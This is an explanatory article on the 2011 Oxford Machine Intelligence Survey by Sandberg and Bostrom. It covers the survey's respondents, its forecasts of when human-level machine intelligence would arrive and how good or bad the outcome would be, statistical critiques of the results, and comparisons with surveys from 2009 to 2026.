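# The 2011 Machine Intelligence Survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom

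## The conference, the questionnaire and the people who answered

The Machine Intelligence Survey was an informal poll about the future of artificial intelligence. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford University, ran it on 16 January 2011 among people attending a conference their institute had organised. Thirty-five of them returned a paper form. Sandberg and Bostrom published the answers in a twelve-page technical report, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). The main result was a median estimate of 2050 for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The form also asked who would build such a machine and how good or bad the outcome would be. Later surveys reused some of its questions.

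### The institute and its conference

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who also studied physics, logic and computational neuroscience. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and was still its director in 2011, according to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*. Sandberg came from computer science. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Stockholm University on neural-network models of memory and joined FHI as a research fellow in 2007, according to the University of Oxford's page *Anders Sandberg*. In 2008 the two wrote a "roadmap" for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as the brain does. Whole brain emulation was also one of the possible answers on their questionnaire.

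FHI, which closed in April 2024, was a small group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who studied very large questions about humanity's future. Its members had worried about AI for years without making it a core part of their academic research. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes the January 2011 meeting as the institute's first conference explicitly about AI and says the institute began turning towards the subject at that time.

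The Winter Intelligence Conference ran from 14 to 17 January at two Oxford colleges, St Catherine's and Jesus. It covered more than AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice, *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, described a meeting of philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, and the first big question it listed was what holds our experiences together. Bryce Huebner spoke on whether groups can be intelligent, Garett Jones on why high cognitive ability seems to benefit a society more than the person who has it, and Jürgen Schmidhuber on what theoretical computer science implies about creativity and consciousness.

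The session on the future of machine intelligence was closer to the poll's subject. Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of machine perception and learning. Moshe Looks of Google argued that enormous data sets might lead to a statistical kind of "intelligence" quite unlike the traditional picture. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed the foresight needed to reach safe and beneficial AI. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, also gave a talk at the conference. The organisers passed round an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks from machines far more capable than people.

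So one of the two people asking the questions had a public position on some of them, and the respondents were his guests. It is unclear how many of them had read the draft or heard him speak before they filled in the form.

The 2011 conference is easy to confuse with a second Winter Intelligence Conference, held in Oxford in December 2012. It included a meeting called AGI Impacts and ran alongside a research conference on artificial general intelligence. A different survey questioned attendees of the 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference.

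### The form

The questionnaire opened by defining human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". Sandberg and Bostrom expressly included tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, so a program that only plays chess, even better than any living person, falls far short of the definition.

The definition still leaves room for interpretation. It sets no condition on cost or speed, so a machine that did an accountant's job far more slowly and expensively than a person might qualify. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the future of AI, raised this problem about such surveys in general in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). In their report, Sandberg and Bostrom also treat HLMI as a synonym for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which means AI able to do the full range of intellectual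 tasks.

Eight questions followed.

| | What the form asked | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When will HLMI arrive, if no global catastrophe halts progress? | A year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or "never" |
| 2 | What type of organisation will get there first? | Probabilities for industry, academia, military or government, a small group or individual, an open source project, other |
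| 3 | How good or bad will the ultimate consequences be? | Probabilities for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe" |
| 4 | Is there a milestone after which HLMI would follow within five years? | Free text |
| 5 | How similar will the first HLMI be to the human brain? | One of three options |
| 6 | What is your main field of work? | Free text |
| 7 | How much had you thought about these issues before the conference? | One of five levels |
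| 8 | How probable is it that IBM's Watson computer will win at Jeopardy in February? | A percentage |

In the third question, "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It was FHI's central concern, but most people outside FHI's circle would not have had a settled estimate of its probability in 2011.

Sandberg and Bostrom report most of their numerical results as medians and quartiles. When 35 answers are ranked in order, the median is the eighteenth. The first and third quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ranking, here about the ninth and the twenty-seventh, so roughly half of the group lies between them. These measures suit the data because one respondent gave the year 10,000 for a 90% chance of HLMI. A single answer like that raises the average of 35 answers by more than two centuries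 but doesn't change the median.

### Who answered

Sandberg and Bostrom put the response rate at about 41%. They received 35 forms, which implies that roughly 85 people could have answered and about 50 did not.

Of the 35 respondents, eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The others came from business, cognitive science, electronics, literature, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychology and sustainable development. Fewer than a quarter worked on AI itself, so it is a stretch to call this a survey of AI experts, though people sometimes list it as one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that in the follow-up Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, 107 of 170 respondents named computer science as their discipline.

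The respondents did share an interest in the subject. The seventh question asked how much they had thought about these issues and offered five levels, from "not at all" to "major research focus". If these count as 1 to 5, the mean was 3.75, a little below the fourth level, "minor research focus / sustained study". (Thirty-five whole numbers cannot average 3.75, so a few people probably left the question blank.) Sandberg and Bostrom read the result as a high degree of self-rated "knowledge and interest". But the question did not ask about knowledge, and someone can think about AI for years without learning much that helps predict when it will arrive.

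### Did the professions disagree?

Sandberg and Bostrom checked whether people's answers depended on their field. They sorted respondents into four groups (philosophy, AI and robotics, general computer science and software engineering, and everyone else) and ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between group averages with the variation within each group. By convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

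Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between the four groups in their views on who would build human-level machine intelligence, how it would turn out, what type of machine it would be or whether Watson would win. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how they rated their own expertise. Merging them into two groups, technical and non-technical, still showed no significant differences. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that views "did not link strongly" to formal background.

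This is much weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the groups were tiny. Take the six philosophers and the eight people in AI and robotics, and suppose that answers within each profession typically lie about 20 percentage points from that profession's average (a standard deviation of 20 points). The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of

20 × √(1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 11 points.

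With so few people, the averages of two groups must differ by about 2.2 standard errors, or some 24 points, to be significantly different in an ordinary two-group test. If the true gap between the professions were 20 points, which is large, a poll of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. Something similar may have happened on the Watson question, where the median was 50% for philosophers and 70% for general academia, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

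The merged comparison is better. It compares about sixteen people with nineteen, and under the same assumption a gap of 14 points would be enough. But it groups philosophers with physicists and people in business, whose views may differ from theirs in either direction.

Sandberg and Bostrom's list of things tested also leaves out the arrival dates, the part of the survey people care about most. Other evidence suggests that professions do differ there. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted a larger collection of predictions, compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by the predictor's job. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for researchers working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The predictions were made over at least twelve years, and people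 who publish a date are a selected group too, so the exact gaps are not very reliable, but differences of decades are still hard to reconcile with the idea that background doesn't matter.

### How far the sample can be trusted

Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey "merely an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and advise taking it with a large grain of salt. In announcing the results, the organisers wrote that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". A reader copied that remark to the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, where another commenter complained that FHI was sampling its friends and associates.

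People chose to come to the conference, and some of them then chose to fill in the form, so the respondents were "self-selected" twice. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that the answers were few, that the questionnaire was simple, and that some attendees came in visiting groups "with presumably correlated views". The groups matter quite a lot, because colleagues who have argued about AI for years do not give independent answers. For example, if all 35 respondents had come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the answers of any two people in a group, the usual correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The survey would then carry about as much information as one with twelve independent respondents. The real reduction is surely smaller, since not everyone came in a group, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many did.

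In *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014), AI Impacts commented that the attendees probably expected AI sooner than equally expert people elsewhere would. It reasoned, reasonably enough, that a conference on AI and its effects on the world attracts people who think those effects are large and near. However, AI Impacts quotes a description of the conference that is narrower than FHI's own notice for January 2011, and calls the event an "AGI impacts conference", so it may have had the December 2012 meeting in mind. The 2011 conference had sessions on collective intelligence and the unity of experience, so it would have selected less strongly for people who expected AI soon.

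Müller and Bostrom's follow-up allows a rough check of AI Impacts' argument. It asked several groups for the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median was 2040 among attendees of the December 2012 conferences, to whom the argument should apply most strongly, and 2050 among the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. The 2011 respondents also said 2050, but their forecast was more optimistic because it was for a harder target. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that does most human professions as well as a typical person. The comparison shows no large bias towards early dates, though the change of definition could be hiding one.

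The second comment, that a 41% response rate limits response bias, is harder to accept. The rate was respectable, and better than the 29% that Müller and Bostrom got from the most-cited authors. But the error in an average depends on two things:

error = (share who did not answer) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not).

The response rate gives only the share of people who did not respond, which here is 0.59. If they would have given an outcome a probability 20 points lower on average than the respondents did, the published average is about 12 points too high. The survey provides no way to tell whether the real difference was 20 points or zero. Some people may not have returned their forms because they had to leave, which would not bias the average. Others may have thought the exercise was silly, and their absence would bias it.

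Some people do refuse because they object to the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether non-respondents held different views, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and their answers did not lean towards later dates, though three people are too few to settle much. Sandberg and Bostrom could not easily have done the same, because their paper forms were anonymous and they could not tell who among the 85 had not returned one. Nobody knows what those 50 or so people thought.

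## When human-level machine intelligence would arrive

The first question on the form asked for the years by which respondents would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Sandberg and Bostrom reported these results:

| Chance of HLMI | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
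| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. One was 90% sure of HLMI by 2050, while another gave it a 10% chance by 2080. Most people rounded their answers to the decade, so Sandberg and Bostrom blurred each answer by about ten years when they drew a smooth curve through the 50% dates. A difference of a few years between this poll's dates and another's therefore means little.

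AI Impacts mistakenly gives 2015 as the first quartile of the 10% dates in its summary of these figures. The first quartile was 2020, and 2015 was the earliest answer.

The condition about catastrophe makes the dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if nothing stops research, and a 20% chance that a catastrophe will stop research before then. That person's overall probability of HLMI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The guests of an institute that studied existential catastrophe may well have had such worries.

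The table also leaves out the "never" answers. Two of the 35 respondents implied that HLMI was impossible. Three more implied that its eventual probability was between 50% and 90%, so they had no 90% date to give. That presumably leaves 33 dated answers in the first two rows and 30 in the last. If "never" counts as later than any year, the 50% median barely moves, from the 17th of 33 answers to the 18th of 35. The 90% median moves from the middle of 30 answers to the 18th of 35, an answer that could be anywhere from 2150 to 2250.

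### How precise is 2050?

If the 33 dated answers were a random sample from a larger population of experts, the range from the 11th-earliest answer to the 23rd would contain that population's median about 96% of the time. Each answer would have an even chance of falling below the median, so the chance that ten or fewer would do so is just under 2%, and the chance that ten or fewer would fall above it is the same. Sandberg and Bostrom do not print the 11th and 23rd answers, but both lie between the quartiles, so the range is no wider than 2040 to 2080.

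The respondents were self-selected conference guests, though, not a random sample. If their answers carried only as much information as twelve independent ones, as in the earlier example of people attending in groups of five, the interval would widen to roughly the quartiles, and it still would not account for the self-selection.

### Earlier polls

Sandberg and Bostrom compared their results with a poll from AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel had asked 21 people there when machines would reach three milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing third grade (the school year for nine-year-olds), 2040 for passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person), and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. The Nobel milestone is the closest to HLMI, since both require scientific creativity.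 Its 10% and 90% dates were 2020 and 2100. The 2011 group gave later dates at all three probability levels, by five years at 50% and by fifty years at 90%.

They also cited an informal 2007 survey in which Bruce Klein, then at the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. The median answer fell between 2030 and 2050, but most respondents were AI optimists.

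Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their results were compatible with these polls, though somewhat more pessimistic about the timescale. But the polls are not independent. Müller and Bostrom note a "significant overlap" between the AGI-09 group and the 2011 one. Sandberg gave a similar explanation in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), writing that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model".

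People polled at a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College were much more sceptical than the Oxford respondents. The meeting marked the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop, and those attending included many prominent AI researchers and a group of graduate students. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never", according to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained and published. Only two of the 35 Oxford respondents thought HLMI impossible. The Dartmouth question was arguably harder because it asked about "every aspect" of intelligence, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

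### The 2012–13 survey and a new definition

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied group, so they wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 answers. Of these, 72 came from attendees of the next Winter Intelligence event, the December 2012 conferences in Oxford. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, 29 from the hundred most-cited AI authors and 26 from the Greek association for AI. Müller and Bostrom kept the 10%, 50% and 90% format so readers could compare the results with earlier polls.

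The December 2012 attendees gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2065 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their 50% date is ten years earlier than that of the 2011 respondents, and their 90% date is 85 years earlier. The most-cited authors gave the same 50% date as the 2011 respondents but an earlier 90% date, 2070.

Much of this probably comes from a change of definition. Müller and Bostrom used HLMI to mean "high-level machine intelligence", which only had to match an ordinary person in most jobs. A machine that did two thirds of professions as well as an ordinary person, but no original science, would meet this definition but not the 2011 one. The change should matter most for the 90% dates, because someone who is nearly sure that machines will do most jobs by 2070 can still doubt that they will do the hardest ones.

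They changed the definition because the phrase "human-level" was elusive and put some people off. In hindsight, they thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. They also changed the procedure by asking which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI before asking when it would arrive, hoping this would make people think about what was involved. So we can't tell how much of the 85 years is due to the definition and how much to the people or the procedure.

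The share of respondents who answered "never" for the 90% date hardly changed, from five of 35 (14%) in 2011 to 16.5% in the 2012–13 survey. Müller and Bostrom posted their paper on the later survey to a preprint server in August 2025, but the responses date from 2012 and 2013.

### From 2016 to 2026

The largest surveys since then are by AI Impacts, which questioned researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on 738 respondents from 2022 and 2,778 from 2023, and compares them with a similar survey from 2016. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys followed the launch of ChatGPT.

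Grace and colleagues used a third definition of HLMI, which required unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than either earlier definition. To get the 50% dates, they fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, rather than taking the median answer. This type of curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

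Two of their experiments show how much the wording matters. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date for this was 2116, some seventy years later than for HLMI, although the two events sound nearly the same. They also asked half of the respondents to give years for fixed probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. If the effect was similar in 2011, asking for probabilities would have given a median well after 2050.

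In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts recommends against reducing such forecasts to the single year with a 50% probability, because experts disagree so much. The middle half of their probabilities for automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. The advice also applies to the 2011 survey, which people usually cite only for the year 2050.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports more recent forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median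 expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at forecasting world events, said 2047.

In 2026, fifteen years after the Oxford poll, the experts' median is again 2050. But the 2026 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is in the later 2050s.

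| Poll | What the machine must do | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 attendees, 2009 | Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence attendees, 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Four groups combined, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI authors, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | – | 2061 | – |
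| AI authors, 2022 | The same | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than most professionals | – | 2050, if before 2100 | – |

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when people are asked. The predictions in the last two rows of the table are both 24 years ahead. The 2011 respondents were more cautious, at 39 years.

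Other forecasters in 2026 expect AGI much sooner than the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on computing power, in the 2030s. The average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in February was a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which also criticises the definition Metaculus uses. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives an even earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. It is narrower than HLMI because it covers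 only one profession.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. The panel's own short-range forecasts also suggest this. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Still, underestimating progress on software tasks over a year or two does not show that 2050 is too late for every non-physical occupation.

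### The question on LessWrong

The original wording was also reused outside academic surveys. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers about the risks of AI, and he put the same questions to the forum's readers in *Survey: Risks from AI*. He copied two of his six questions, on dates and milestones, word for word from the Oxford form.

Readers' 50% dates were mostly between 2040 and 2060, close to the Oxford answers. One reader wrote 2020 and another 2110. A self-described contrarian answered "never" and called AI "Cargo Cultism". Another gave 2082 as a 90% date and mentioned that they would turn 100 that year, which suggests that some of these dates involved little calculation. Several objected to the question itself. One asked whether a catastrophe had to stop progress completely or only slow it down, and noted that the answer could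 change 90% dates considerably.

The researchers had trouble with "human-level" too. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, replaced the question with one about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, gave no dates and observed that human-level intelligence always seems to come later than people expect. A reader of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* told Kruel that the concept was "systematically causing trouble", and Kruel eventually dropped it. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves the final version of his questions, which covers AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This version leaves out the common sense and social skills in the 2011 definition.

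The best-known reply came from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His 50% date, 2028, was the same as the Oxford group's 10% date. Legg later told TIME that he had first predicted 2028 more than two decades earlier, so he already held this view when Kruel asked him.

Legg also described his forecast as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, and wrote at the end of 2011 that he was leaving it unchanged. Counted from the end of 2011, such a curve reaches 10% in about 2021, 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2036. The two versions of his forecast have nearly the same 50% date, but their 90% dates are 14 years apart. Legg's 90% dates differed this much even though he had thought about the question for a decade, so those of conference guests filling in a paper form deserve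 even less weight.

### What Sandberg and Bostrom thought

In the 2011 report, Sandberg and Bostrom presented it as the participants' view that human-level machine intelligence had a "macroscopic probability" of occurring by mid-century, but gave no date of their own.

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the median answers to the larger 2012–13 survey put too little probability on late dates. Even if science continued without serious disruption, a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him. The 2011 respondents' 90% date of 2150 was closer to his view.

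More recently, Bostrom has written about when it would be best for superintelligence to arrive, rather than when it will. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and weighs the dangers of haste against the harms of delay for people now alive.

### Scoring the dates in December 2026

None of the respondents' 50% or 90% dates have passed yet. The earliest are 2030 and 2050, respectively. Only some of the 10% dates have passed. At least a quarter of the dated answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2020 or sooner, and it did not. This counts little against those respondents, because they thought it 90% likely that HLMI would not arrive by their date.

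The end of 2028 will be more informative. The median Oxford respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, and Legg gave it 50%. Its arrival by that date would favour Legg's forecast by 50 to 10, or five to one, while its absence would favour the Oxford median by only 90 to 50, or less than two to one. Either outcome would be a single event, so the 33 dated answers would not amount to 33 separate tests.

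The 1972 poll is the only one here old enough to check properly against what happened. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. In the figures Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 1% said ten years, 17% said twenty and 19% said fifty, and all of those dates had passed by 2022. The largest group, 25%, said more than fifty years.

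Scoring the 2011 answers will also require someone to decide when HLMI has arrived, and people may disagree about that for years. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed this problem by having a majority of its own panel decide. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey had no such rule, so if a machine replaced people in most cognitive tasks but not "virtually all" of them, people could dispute whether the respondents' dates were right.

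## How good or bad the outcome would be

The third question was about the "ultimate consequences" of human-level and "beyond human-level" machine intelligence. Respondents divided their probability among five options: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad/existential catastrophe.

The answers are probabilities for how things would turn out if someone created HLMI, not forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity by some date. A person who thought HLMI very unlikely could still give the worst outcome a high probability. The question also has no deadline, and "ultimate" consequences might come centuries after the first such machine. The worst category covers more than extinction. A permanent global dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it, and "extremely bad" could also include a terrible disaster from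 which people eventually recovered.

### Why the answers had two peaks

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the answers as bimodal, with more weight on the two extremes than on the outcomes in between. They report that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the pattern doesn't just reflect a split between optimists and pessimists.

Averages alone can't distinguish these two situations. Here are two invented groups of ten people, with their answers in per cent:

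| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, each of five optimists | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Group A, each of five pessimists | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| **Group A, average** | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Group B, each of ten people | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| **Group B, average** | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |

Everyone in group B has a reason to support AI safety work, while the optimists in group A see no risk of catastrophe to reduce.

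The correlations that Sandberg and Bostrom report, discussed below, give some support to their reading. In group A, the probabilities for "extremely good" and "extremely bad" have a correlation of −1, the most negative possible. If the real data had a split nearly that clean, the correlation between these two probabilities would have been among the strong ones. It wasn't, though a milder split could have gone unnoticed.

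A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, with a much larger sample, had similar results. In it, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, though giving just 1% to each was enough to be counted. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

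One respondent suggested that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, with great benefits alongside an "extraordinary need for control". The five categories are alternatives, so someone who expected a single future with enormous benefits and enormous dangers had to choose one category or split the probability between the two ends. Some of the probability on both extremes may therefore have come from people who expected both together, rather than from people unsure which would happen.

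### The 33% figure

Sandberg and Bostrom published the outcome results as a chart, without percentages in the text. The often-repeated 33% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome comes from a reader's comment in the LessWrong thread *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*. The reader did not give a source for the figure or say whether it was a mean or a median. It is unconfirmed, so it isn't reliable enough to cite as a finding of the report.

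### Three correlations

Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for links between people's answers to different questions. Three correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and all three involved outcomes:

- People who gave later dates for a 10% chance of HLMI also gave a neutral outcome a higher probability (0.8).
- People who thought an open source project more likely to get there first gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability (0.64).
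- People who put more probability on "other" developers gave a neutral outcome a higher probability (0.66).

At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated answers will look significantly correlated by chance. Sandberg and Bostrom counted 120 pairs, so they expected about six false alarms. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of pairs. A correlation then counts as significant only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 2,400 times.

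The count of 120 pairs is a small mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom had 17 variables, which matches the survey form: three dates, six types of developer, five outcomes, and one each for similarity to the brain, previous thought and Watson. That makes 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs, while 120 is the number for 16 variables. The mistake changes nothing important, because all three correlations pass the test with either count. With 35 respondents, the threshold is roughly 0.56 for 120 pairs and 0.57 for 136.

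There are better reasons to give these links little weight. The correction protects against chance, but a single unusual respondent can create a strong correlation in a sample this small. Suppose 32 people's 10% dates typically vary by seven years around 2026, their probabilities for a neutral outcome vary by ten points around 10%, and the two are unrelated. Adding one sceptic who answers 2080 and 90% would raise the correlation from zero to about 0.65, which would pass the test. Someone at the conference did give 2080 as a 10% date, fifty years after the third quartile.

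The other two correlations have a similar weakness. Respondents generally gave open source projects and "other" developers small probabilities, so a few people who gave large ones could have produced the whole effect. People who expect AI late may also expect it to have smaller effects. But the open source result is at most evidence about which opinions go together among conference guests, not a reason to think that open source AI would turn out better.

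### The 2008 survey

An earlier survey by the same researchers, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), collected best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100 from participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The median estimate for human extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4% from all wars together, 2% from the worst engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear war. For extinction from any cause, the median was 19%.

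The 5% is not comparable with answers to the 2011 question, because it had a deadline, covered only extinction and did not assume that anyone would build such an AI. Take someone who thinks there is a 75% chance of superintelligent AI before 2100 and a 20% chance that its consequences will belong in the worst box, with a third of that 20% being extinction before 2100. The answer on the 2008 form would be

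0.75 × 0.20 × 1/3 = 5%,

and on the 2011 form it would be 20%. So a higher number in 2011 would not show that anyone had become more worried.

Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the 2008 medians, although they noted that some blanks might have meant zero. If so, the true medians were lower.

A 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, is a closer match for the 2008 question. It also asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among fifteen experts on existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The existential-risk experts' median was almost the same as the 2008 audience's and about twelve times the superforecasters'.

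### The same five boxes in later surveys

Müller and Bostrom kept the five outcomes in their 2012–13 survey. They asked about the overall impact "on humanity, in the long run", and their online form showed respondents whether their probabilities added up to 100%. The paper form had no such check. These are the mean answers, in per cent:

| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
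|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, Oxford (72 people) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference (43) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Most-cited AI authors (29) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Greek AI association (26) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| All (170) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Only the Oxford AGI group clearly shows the 2011 pattern, in which extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are both rated considerably more likely than a neutral one. The most-cited authors mostly expected a good but not extremely good outcome.

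The AI Impacts surveys use nearly the same categories but add an example to the worst one, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median for "extremely good" halved from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

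The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers are very pessimistic. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the share who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. That 9% alone contributed at least 4.5 points to the 2022 mean of 14%. Müller and Bostrom's 18% should therefore be compared with the means of 14% and 9%, rather than the median of 5%.

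The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked roughly half of their respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad", the worst of the five outcomes. The higher mean is odd, because almost anything that fits the direct question should also count as "extremely bad", and the direct question doesn't assume that HLMI will exist. Perhaps people give a catastrophe a lower probability when they have to divide 100 points among five outcomes.

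### Did FHI just ask its friends?

The LessWrong reader who complained that FHI sampled its friends also supplied the 33% figure, and wanted to adjust it partly because FHI seemed "a bit of a doom-mongering organisation". The remark about FHI's motives is only an insinuation, but the complaint about sampling is a good one, and Müller and Bostrom's results support it.

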